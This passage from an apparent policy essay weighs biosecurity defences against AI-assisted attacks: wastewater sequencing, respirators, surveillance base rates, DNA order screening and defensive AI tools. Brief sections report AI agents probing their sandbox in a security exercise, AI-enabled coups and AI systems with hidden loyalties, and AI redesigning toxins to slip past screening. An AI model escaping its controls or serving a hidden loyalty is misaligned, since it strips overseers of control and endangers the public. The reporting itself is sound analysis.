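A biosecurity specialist at the Institute for Progress, who writes online as oliviahelens and helped draft the institute's proposals, makes the boldest version of the claim: "we can be certain" that such steps will make the future safer "regardless of how AI development proceeds". The institute argued more cautiously that resilience is worth building now because defences take time to build. It also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers are held back by a lack of know-how, while defenders mostly need factories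 and equipment.

If the bolder claim is right, early-detection measures pass the no-regret test from climate policy. Here, that means they are worth their cost even if AI gives attackers little help, and still work if it gives them a lot.

### How much AI helps a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI's help with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.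 They worked with a harmless virus and had no teacher.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

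The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that AI does not help. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also reached more of the intermediate steps at 21 of 22 points. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

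Forecasters had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The forecasters had some reason to expect this. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

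AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The laboratory result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but nobody has yet published a similar laboratory trial with them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices,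 because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers.

A government can't tell how much AI has raised the risk of an engineered epidemic, but it can still decide to look for epidemics because natural ones are common.

### Hospital reports, sewage tests and sequencing

Biosurveillance is continuous monitoring for signs of infectious disease. The oldest method is to collect reports from doctors, laboratories and emergency departments. It needs little new equipment, but it can detect an outbreak only after people fall ill and seek care. It is also poor at detecting a new disease that looks like a familiar one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that Covid reached the United States during flu season, so its first patients looked like ordinary flu cases.

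Sewage testing works even if no one sees a doctor. Staff take a sample at a treatment works and run a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. Searching sewage for viruses predates PCR. It began in the 1960s, when health officials used it against polio, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*.

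Sewage monitoring has also been useful against polio, a threat unrelated to AI. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. Britain recorded no case of paralysis. In New York State that summer, doctors discovered the virus only after it had paralysed a young man, and tests on stored sewage then showed that it had been spreading for weeks.

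Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, whereas a PCR test finds only what it was designed to detect. Software then searches the fragments for anything unusual. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), the founding proposal for this kind of network, suggested looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common, even if no scientist has seen it before. This could reveal a pathogen that someone had altered to evade existing tests.

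Viruses that infect people are hard to find in sewage. Most of the genetic material there comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses infect bacteria, as *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains.

### How many people fall ill before the alarm

Simon Grimm and colleagues at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which grew out of the 2021 proposal, estimated in 2023 how much sequencing this takes. They combined sewage data from several studies with infection rates. If 1 percent of a population caught the Covid virus in a week, the virus would make up between 0.38 and 240 of every billion fragments sequenced. The range probably reflects differences between sewers and in how laboratories prepare samples.

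Suppose the software needs ten fragments of a new virus to raise an alarm, and a laboratory reads a billion fragments per sample. With the best method, the laboratory would find ten when about 0.04 percent of people had caught the virus within a week. If infections double every four days, about 0.06 percent would have caught it by then in total, or 600 people in a city of a million. With the worst method, a quarter of the city would have to catch it in one week. Ten fragments may also be too few to detect an unfamiliar virus, so more than 600 people could be infected before the alarm.

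Grimm and colleagues found that adding chemical probes that target chosen viruses cut the yearly cost of catching a Covid-like virus early by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes work only for viruses similar to the chosen ones, and they may make the system less sensitive to unknown viruses, which sequencing is mainly meant to detect.

It is now possible to sequence a billion genetic fragments from a single wastewater sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,206 samples sequenced to that depth, collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The results followed the rise and fall of Covid, flu and the respiratory virus RSV in clinical data. This shows that the method can track known epidemics, but not yet that it would detect a new one in time. The sites serve 13 million people,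 about 4 percent of Americans, so an outbreak elsewhere might grow large before it reached one of them.

The $80 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for early warning would cover 16,000 samples, or about 300 sites sampled weekly, if each sample cost $5,000 to collect, sequence and analyse. Some respiratory pathogens may barely show up in sewage, and many rural homes use septic tanks, so sequencing samples from travellers and patients is also important. The review *SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Genomic Surveillance* (2023) calls sewage sequencing cost-effective but says it can never fully replace other kinds of monitoring.

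### What 12 days are worth

If an epidemic doubles every *T* days, a signal that arrives *d* days earlier reduces the number of infections at the start of the response by this factor:

*reduction = 2^(d ÷ T)*

Suppose doctors would notice a new disease once 80,000 people had caught it, and sequencing would reveal it 12 days earlier. If infections double every four days, 12 days is three doublings, so the earlier response would begin at 10,000 infections, one-eighth as many. The table shows total infections 24 days after doctors would have noticed the disease.

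| Response | Starts at the doctors' signal | Starts 12 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| Infections double every eight days instead of four | 640,000 | 226,000 |
| New infections halve every eight days | 220,000 | 29,000 |

The early signal helps only if officials respond to it. If they spend the 12 days confirming it and arguing about who should act, the result is the same as if they had waited for the doctors. If the response only slows the spread, the benefit is less than threefold, because the epidemic also has 12 more days to grow while the response is in place. The benefit is close to eightfold only if the response makes the epidemic shrink.

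The United States and South Korea both found their first Covid case on 20 January 2020. South Korea quickly allowed private laboratories to test patients and contained its first wave without a national lockdown. In the United States, the only authorised test was faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own on patients until late February. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the two countries had the same technology, but South Korea had emergency rules ready.

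Twelve days may also be an overestimate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that sewage tests led the rise in Covid cases by four to seven days, which at the same doubling time would cut infections by a factor of 2 to 3.4. They cite a 2020 study of New Haven, Connecticut, by Jordan Peccia and colleagues. It found that sewage was six to eight days ahead of test results by the date they were reported, but at most two days ahead by the date people took the tests. Much of the lead therefore came from slow reporting, which a health department could also fix directly. Sequencing could gain more time on a disease that people aren't being tested for, but nobody has yet shown how much in a real outbreak.

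### BioWatch

The United States built an early-warning system for biological attacks, called BioWatch, but it worked badly. It began in 2003, after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. It draws air through about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, and laboratories test the filters for a few known agents. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it takes 12 to 36 hours after catching an agent to decide whether it is a threat.

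BioWatch cost about $1 billion in its first decade. By 2014 it had raised about 150 alarms, none of them caused by an attack. Officials objected to the term "false alarm" because the tests had usually detected real genetic material from harmless natural relatives of the targeted agents, but that distinction hardly matters to a city deciding whether to hand out antibiotics.

In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that a planned automated version of BioWatch could cost $5.8 billion over its lifetime. The government cancelled that version in 2014. The next year the GAO found that officials had no reliable information about what the existing system could detect, and so no basis for deciding whether to improve it. BioWatch played no part in detecting Covid because it was designed to detect a cloud of a known agent.

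A sequencing network could also raise many false alarms. If 300 sites are sampled weekly and one sample in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, there would be about 16 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new pathogen appears once in ten years, officials would investigate about 156 false alarms for every real one. They can manage this if the next step is cheap, such as retesting the sample and checking nearby sites, and if they take disruptive or expensive action only after several signals point to an outbreak. Operators could regularly measure the system's sensitivity by secretly adding harmless material to samples.

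### Money for sewage monitoring

The American sewage-monitoring network began as a response to Covid. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the federal government spent about $500 million on it between 2021 and 2024, that it covered about 47 percent of the population, and that it now covers about 42 percent. That is roughly 80 cents a year for each person covered. The network has never had permanent funding, and the Trump administration proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million to about $25 million for 2026.

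Cuts elsewhere also make it harder to respond to outbreaks detected by the network. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, most of it from grants that paid for disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing. Some states sued, but many have not got the money back.

In 2022, England closed its national programme for tracking Covid in sewage but kept testing sewage for polio, and Scotland kept its own Covid programme. As in the United States, most of the funding came during the emergency and ended soon after.

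### The Belfer Center's plan

*Deterrence by Resilience*, which the Belfer Center published in August 2026, is the most detailed proposal for ending this cycle. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The plan also covers vaccines, drug supplies, tracing the source of an attack, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. For detection, it recommends that the government:

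- set national targets for how many people monitoring covers and how quickly it finds an outbreak;
- require metagenomic sequencing at all sewage sites within five years, and keep PCR tests for known priorities;
- pay laboratories to return priority sequences the next day, from sites covering 80 percent of the population;
- create a trust fund outside the yearly budget, with extra money released automatically when an outbreak passes a set threshold;
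- hire private companies, on contracts of five to ten years, to build and run the system;
- have people review any alarm that AI raises before anyone takes serious action.

The plan also calls for binding privacy rules, including the removal of human genetic material from the data. Its most useful idea for the climate test is to link sewage results to specific actions by hospitals and health agencies, such as more testing. The value of an early signal depends on what people do with it.

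Long contracts are more doubtful. Companies want them before they invest, but the sensitivity of sequencing is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. A government that signs for ten years may be paying for another BioWatch. The government could instead commit long-term funding to outbreak detection, buy the technology in stages, and renew contracts only if the operator finds the test material.

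The plan's title also contains a claim that is hard to test, which is that attackers will be less likely to try if they think an attack will fail. This may be true of a government weighing benefits against drawbacks, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to cause panic, and an AI system acting on its own might not respond to deterrence at all. Detection should therefore be justified by the harm it prevents.

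### Does monitoring qualify?

PCR testing of sewage in large cities is a no-regret measure only where the health department acts on the results. At 80 cents a person, a city of a million would spend $800,000 a year. If a hospital admission costs $20,000, the testing pays for itself by preventing 40 admissions a year. Such a city has a few thousand admissions for respiratory viruses in a typical year, and earlier vaccination or warnings to care homes might prevent that many. Testing costs more per person in small towns, because each site covers fewer people.

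Metagenomic sequencing is a low-regret measure. If a pandemic costs the United States $10 trillion and happens once in 50 years, the average loss is $200 billion a year. Spending $80 million a year would be worthwhile if it prevented 0.04 percent of that loss. But the same calculation would have justified BioWatch. When the possible loss is so large, almost any spending seems to pay off, so the case for sequencing depends on evidence that it works. If it finds new diseases no sooner than doctors do, the money is mostly wasted.

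Monitoring would help less against more capable attackers than its advocates suggest. The calculation of early doublings assumes that an epidemic starts small. An attacker who released a pathogen in many airports at once could infect thousands of people on the first day, so infections might reach 10,000, the number at which sequencing raised the alarm, within days. Monitoring would still help to identify the pathogen and show where it had spread. Biological resilience therefore probably makes the world safer in most futures, but no particular system is certain to, and none will unless detection leads to a response.

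### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning the air works even if no one has detected an outbreak or identified the pathogen. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, pass indoor air through fine filters, or kill microbes with ultraviolet light. A newer option, far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can run while people are in the room.

If fresh air, settling and natural decay remove the virus from a room's air at a rate equal to three air changes an hour, a filter that adds three more will roughly halve the amount of virus in the air. The filter does much less to protect two people talking face to face, and does nothing to prevent infections caught at home.

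Suppose an office of 50 people loses two working days per person each year to respiratory infections. At $300 a day, that is $30,000. Filters that cost $3,000 a year break even if they prevent 10 percent of the infections. If staff catch a quarter of their infections from the office's shared air and the filters halve these, the filters prevent 12.5 percent of all infections and the office gains $750. If staff catch only a tenth of their infections that way, the office loses $1,500.

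Trials have not settled which is closer to the truth. In 2023, Julii Brainard and colleagues at the University of East Anglia reviewed 32 studies of air treatment in real buildings and found no strong evidence that it protects people from respiratory infections. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear difference in its main comparison, but about 12 percent fewer infections in another analysis. A trial could easily miss an effect of that size, yet it would matter in a care home, where infections kill people. The Institute for Progress proposes large trials of far-UVC and of glycol vapours, which also kill airborne microbes, before updating building standards. That order is sensible because a trial costs far less than refitting every school.

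Bringing a badly ventilated building up to existing standards is close to no-regret, especially if outdoor smoke or pollution is a problem, because filters remove those too. Buying extra equipment for every building is low-regret at best until the trial results are in, and it would be a poor use of money for buildings where people spend little time together.

### Stored respirators

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 94 or 95 percent of fine particles, depending on the standard. Like clean air, it works against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Factories cannot produce enough respirators in the first weeks of a pandemic. The United States handed out about 85 million from its national stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. When Covid arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators, and officials estimated that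 a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion.

The everyday benefit of respirators over ordinary medical masks is uncertain. In a trial published in 2019, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues followed 2,862 American health workers over four flu seasons. Workers had confirmed flu in 8.2 percent of the seasons they spent in the respirator group and 7.2 percent of those they spent in the medical mask group, a difference that chance could explain. They wore the respirators only near patients, so they may have caught flu elsewhere, and a deadlier disease would give them more reason to wear respirators all day. But a hospital should not count on respirators to save it money in an ordinary winter.

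The cost depends on how the hospital manages the stock. Suppose it has 1,000 staff who see patients and wants two respirators a day for each of them for 60 days. That is 120,000 respirators, or $96,000 at 80 cents each. If they expire unused after five years, the hospital wastes about $19,000 a year. If it normally uses 24,000 a year, it can use the oldest first and replace them, so none expires and its only extra costs are storage and buying early. Reusable rubber respirators for all 1,000 staff would cost $40,000 at $40 each with spare filters, or $4,000 a year if they last ten years, but staff find them less comfortable and have to clean them.

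A rotating or reusable reserve is a low-regret measure for hospitals and care homes. It comes close to no-regret because natural pandemics also cause shortages, but a hospital may go decades without needing it. A national reserve is also low-regret if the government budgets for replacing its stock. Without that money, the stock will probably have expired or run out by the next pandemic, as most of the US reserve had by 2020.

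## Defences that depend on watching people

A respirator protects a nurse no matter who released the virus, whereas surveillance is meant to find attackers before they act. If AI one day lets a single person cause mass deaths, and nobody knows in advance who that person will be, prevention seems to require knowing what everyone is doing.

### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

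His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things characterise that condition:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
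3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, and considers what could stop them if one person could easily make a weapon. Secrecy fails because other scientists can rediscover the method. The threat of prison does not deter someone who is ready to die. Controlling materials fails if the materials are everywhere.

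Reducing the number of would-be attackers may also do little. Suppose that causing devastation requires between one and a thousand attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that a thousand would-be attackers exist. Halving their number would then remove only about 10 percent of the risk. A surveillance system that catches half of them would have the same effect.

That leaves monitoring everyone closely enough to intercept an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers. If each tag cost about $140 a year, equipping everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global GDP. He also expects that such a system, if it worked, would prevent most cases of many ordinary crimes and perhaps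 save money overall.

For people deciding what to prepare now, the most important point is that a dangerous recipe could spread within hours, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He gives no overall verdict, and says the argument for surveillance is about as strong as his hypothesis is probable.

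How much of this applies to AI today depends on whether attackers still need something scarce. In the 2025 laboratory trial described earlier, nearly all the novices failed even with AI's help. As long as an attack requires rare skills or unusual purchases, a government can watch those purchases and leave everyone else alone.

### Six attackers among 60 million people

Suppose six people in a country of 60 million would carry out such an attack, and software screens everyone. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent people, which would be an excellent result for software that judges behaviour, it flags about 60,000 people. At most six of them are attackers, so a flagged person has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one.

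Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this software flags would mean jailing 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. The table shows how accurate the software would have to be, assuming it misses no plotters. The last column uses Bostrom's figure of one attacker per million people.

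| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Per attacker, if there are 6 | Per attacker, if there are 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 600 | 100 | 10 |

A supporter of surveillance can reply that a flag would lead to an investigation, not imprisonment. If each investigation took ten hours, 60,000 of them would take about 350 investigators a year, which a government could afford. A second check with the same error rate would reduce the 60,000 to about 60.

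This reply works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A microbiology student who writes crime novels may look suspicious to both the software and the investigator. Officials also could not measure the error rates well, because they would have almost no real attackers to test the system on. A system like the freedom tag runs all the time. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people every day, it would produce nearly 22 million flags a year, and the country would need about 130,000 investigators.

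The system would also miss people. If it has a 90 percent chance of catching each attacker, it has only a 53 percent chance of catching all six. To have a 95 percent chance of catching all six, it would have to catch each one more than 99 percent of the time. A 90 percent detection rate is therefore not enough if one attacker can cause a catastrophe. Attackers who know about the system will try to avoid whatever triggers it.

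### Who controls the system

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is a prominent critic of this approach. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued that even despots used to have limited attention, which left people some room to live freely or organise opposition. He warned that AI could remove that limit by interpreting surveillance data, letting a political elite of 500 people control a country. He also noted that soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and credited such people with allowing the Berlin Wall to open.

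Buterin would rather develop technology that makes defending easier than attacking. Secure computers reduce the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the need to police people who spread a disease. In *d/acc* (2025) he responded to the freedom tag by arguing that central authorities are often a source of risk. During Covid, for example, the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne, and governments had earlier funded research that may have caused the pandemic, though this is disputed. He therefore wants protection that does not depend on good people being in charge. Offline backups, security keys and clean air meet that condition because none of them requires identifying suspects.

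The weakness of Buterin's approach is that some attacks may have no good defence. Bostrom notes that technology to protect against nuclear weapons may never be possible, and Buterin accepts that defensive technology does not work in every domain. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that defence would keep pace if AI capabilities grew very quickly. The main question is whether cheap means of mass killing will arrive without cheap protection against them, and nobody knows the answer.

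Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give another reason for caution in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could do the work of those who might refuse. The paper warns about AI systems made loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful systems.

Their concern is much broader than surveillance, but it clearly applies to a national screening system. Whoever controls software that searches for six attackers can also use it to search for strike organisers, journalists' sources and army officers who seem reluctant. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. With AI, a far smaller group might be able to do the same.

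Bostrom suggests a safeguard in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information they need. This would protect against a corrupt official, but it would do much less against someone who had already taken control of those bodies.

### What happened to data collected for one purpose

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which users had been near each other, so that health officials could trace Covid infections. Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under ordinary criminal law, and that they had already used it in a murder investigation. By then nearly 80 percent of residents were taking part. The minister who had given the assurance admitted that he had not thought of the criminal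 procedure law when he gave it. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

This is function creep, although nobody appears to have planned it. Solving a murder is a real benefit, but people who doubt official promises may be less likely to cooperate in the next epidemic.

Data can also be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a hack of a customer-service contractor's system might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent the documents to appeal decisions about their age. Criminals can use such photos to open accounts or take out loans in someone else's name, so collecting them to protect children also made impersonation easier.

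The European Union's dispute over scanning private messages concerns child abuse rather than AI, but it shows how surveillance powers can grow and shrink. Since 2021 a temporary exemption from privacy rules had let companies voluntarily scan messages for abuse images. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes the deadlock that followed. The European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages in 2023, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the talks between governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

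In March 2026 Parliament refused by one vote to extend the temporary exemption, which expired on 3 April. It was revived in July, although more members voted against it than for it. Sims explains in *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan* that blocking it would have taken an absolute majority of 361 votes. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the revived rules exclude encrypted messages and scanning on a user's device before encryption. A person must also confirm any suspected case before a company reports it to the authorities.

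The exemption now lasts until April 2028, and talks on permanent rules continue. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out. They had not settled whether voluntary scanning may look for new images and for grooming, where an adult tries to gain a child's trust in order to abuse them. They also disagreed about whether to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval. Government representatives were due to discuss their position on 2 December, before talks with Parliament on 8 December. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament and longtime opponent of scanning, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against the plan.

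Extending the scanning to new abuse images would make it less reliable. Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* cites a study for the European Parliament which found that software recognises known abuse images accurately but cannot yet detect unknown ones reliably. If people sent a billion pictures a day through a service and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, staff would have to look at 10,000 innocent private pictures every day.

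The EU case also shows that surveillance powers do not always expand. The exemption had an expiry date, so politicians had to vote on it again, and opponents used those votes to win limits. Still, a temporary measure from 2021 will have lasted almost seven years, with one short gap.

### Narrower designs

Some systems can provide much of the same protection with less personal data. In 2020 Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system in which phones exchanged random codes, and health authorities never received a list of who had met whom. Buterin recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove one fact without revealing anything else. A website could use them to confirm that a visitor is over 18 without seeing an identity document, so it would have no copies that could be stolen.

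Sewage monitoring gathers health information about a whole city without identifying anyone, because the sample mixes the waste of hundreds of thousands of people. But a sample from a single building can lead to particular people. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the Covid virus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested 311 residents and found two infected. The monitoring worked well in that case. Sampling more people together gives more privacy but dilutes the signal.

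Sequencing also reads human DNA. In 2023 researchers at the University of Florida reported that they could recover human DNA from water, sand and air, intact enough to read some people's genetic variants. Function creep is possible here too, since police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used sewage tests in their work against illegal drugs. A sensible law would set a minimum number of people per sample, require laboratories to delete human sequences before storing or sharing the data, as the Belfer Center's plan would, and ban police use.

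Checking orders for synthetic DNA affects far fewer people. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence would usually have to buy some. Before shipping, the company compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

Suppose a country has 30,000 such buyers and the checks wrongly flag 1 percent of them a year, ten times the error rate of the population screen. The checks would flag 300 innocent buyers, compared with 60,000 innocent people under the population screen. If one of the six attackers has to place an order and the checks catch it, there are 300 false alarms for one real attacker, compared with 10,000 per attacker under the population screen. A false alarm also does less harm, because most scientists can clear it up with a phone call to their laboratory.

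Most of these checks are voluntary. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that by a common estimate covers about 80 percent of the market, have agreed to screen. A 2024 White House framework would require only American scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but Parliament and the member states must approve it before it can take effect.

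The checks also have gaps. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let buyers avoid suppliers. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, so that not everyone can buy such a machine. Checks at those companies would affect only researchers.

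### A checklist

Before approving any measure that collects information about people, officials should ask:

1. Does it work at the real base rate? They should multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of innocent people it covers, and compare the result with the number of real cases they expect.
2. Can it be narrower? It may be possible to check a purchase instead of a person, or a pooled sample instead of an individual one.
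3. Who holds the data, and which existing laws let others demand it? Singapore's ministers did not check this before they made their promise.
4. When is the data deleted? A website that has confirmed a user's age no longer needs a photo of the user's passport.
5. Can it be switched off? An expiry date helps only if renewal needs a fresh vote and the operator can really dismantle the equipment and delete the copies.

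The last question should also cover a hostile successor, because a government willing to switch a system off may be followed by one that is not.

### Why most of these measures fail the test

The strongest argument for watching everyone is that one person might someday be able to kill millions with ordinary goods, with no protection available. Most people would then accept a great deal of surveillance, but the system would have to be in place already. The strongest argument against it is that a dictator who controlled such a system might never lose power, because opponents could not organise without being noticed. Minimax regret does not settle the choice, because either option could end in disaster. The decision depends on how likely people think each disaster is, and they disagree about that.

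Freedom tags more clearly fail the climate test. In a future where AI changes little, tagging 60 million people would cost $8.4 billion a year at Bostrom's price, and would also reduce privacy and lead to thousands of false accusations. The reduction in crime might make up for the expense. But in another plausible future, an abusive government inherits the system and uses it to do harm, so the tags are not no-regret. They are not low-regret either, because that harm could be large and may be impossible to reverse. Smaller schemes such as compulsory identity checks or scanning everyone's messages usually fail for similar reasons, since they collect data about millions of innocent people to find a few guilty ones.

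Checking DNA orders is low-regret. Few people try to buy dangerous sequences today, so the checks may achieve little if AI doesn't make such attempts more common. But some screening software is free, and the 300 false alarms a year would cost $36,000 if each took two hours at $60 an hour. Pooled sewage testing keeps its earlier rating, provided the law limits what laboratories may look for and store.

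Bostrom's argument would become much stronger if attackers no longer needed scarce materials or skills. A government could decide in advance what evidence would show this, such as a trial in which most novices using AI complete every step with supplies that anyone can buy without checks. If such evidence appeared, the government could reconsider broader surveillance then, rather than in the panic after an attack.

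## AI systems used as defensive tools, and what they make us depend on

AI can help protect a population without monitoring all of it. Hospitals, banks and software makers also use it to monitor their own networks, payments and code, where a false alarm usually takes an employee a few minutes to check and does not make anyone a terrorism suspect.

One use is sorting security alerts. Security software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as a login from a new country, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. An AI tool checks what an analyst would check, such as whether the employee is travelling, which files the account has opened, and whether other accounts have behaved the same way. It then closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to a person. Some tools can also act on their own, such as by disconnecting a laptop from the network.

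Other tools look for flaws in software and propose repairs. CSIS describes agents that scan newly written code and correct weaknesses. Demand for such tools may grow because some experts warn that more than 10 percent of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities.

Blocking fraud is the most established defensive use of AI. A model learns from past records what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) reports that banks check payments this way within milliseconds and that e-mail providers catch phishing messages that fixed rules miss.

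### What the tools have achieved

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 148 security analysts to investigate two staged incidents, some with an AI tool and some without. Those with the tool were 45 to 61 percent faster and 22 to 29 percent more accurate. Dropzone AI, which sells the tool, commissioned the test. With only two staged incidents, the test is also little guide to how analysts would use the tool after a year of routine work.

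IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covers 600 organisations that had suffered one. Those that used AI and automation extensively in their security reported an average cost of $3.62 million, compared with $5.52 million for those that used none, and they found and contained the breach about 80 days sooner. IBM sells such tools, and its figures do not separate AI from ordinary automation. Organisations that can afford AI tools may also have more staff and better backups, which could explain some of the difference. The same problem weakens the Cyber Essentials claims data. Because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, the comparison cannot show whether the tools prevent breaches.

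The American defence research agency DARPA ran a better test, because the organisers had planted flaws in the code and could count how many were found. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on about 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. No single system did as well as all seven combined, so a customer who buys one should expect worse results.

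The trade body UK Finance reported that British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised payments in 2024, or 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take. That total covers all the banks' security systems, and UK Finance did not separate out AI's share. The total also excludes payments that victims are tricked into making themselves, as Arup's employee was.

In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments so that it could close the gaps they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not released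 a new version.

There is decent evidence that AI tools save analysts time and find flaws, including those from Anthropic's partner programme, but much less evidence about how much loss they prevent in an ordinary hospital. CSIS, which strongly favours AI defences, concedes that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

### Is it riskier to refuse them?

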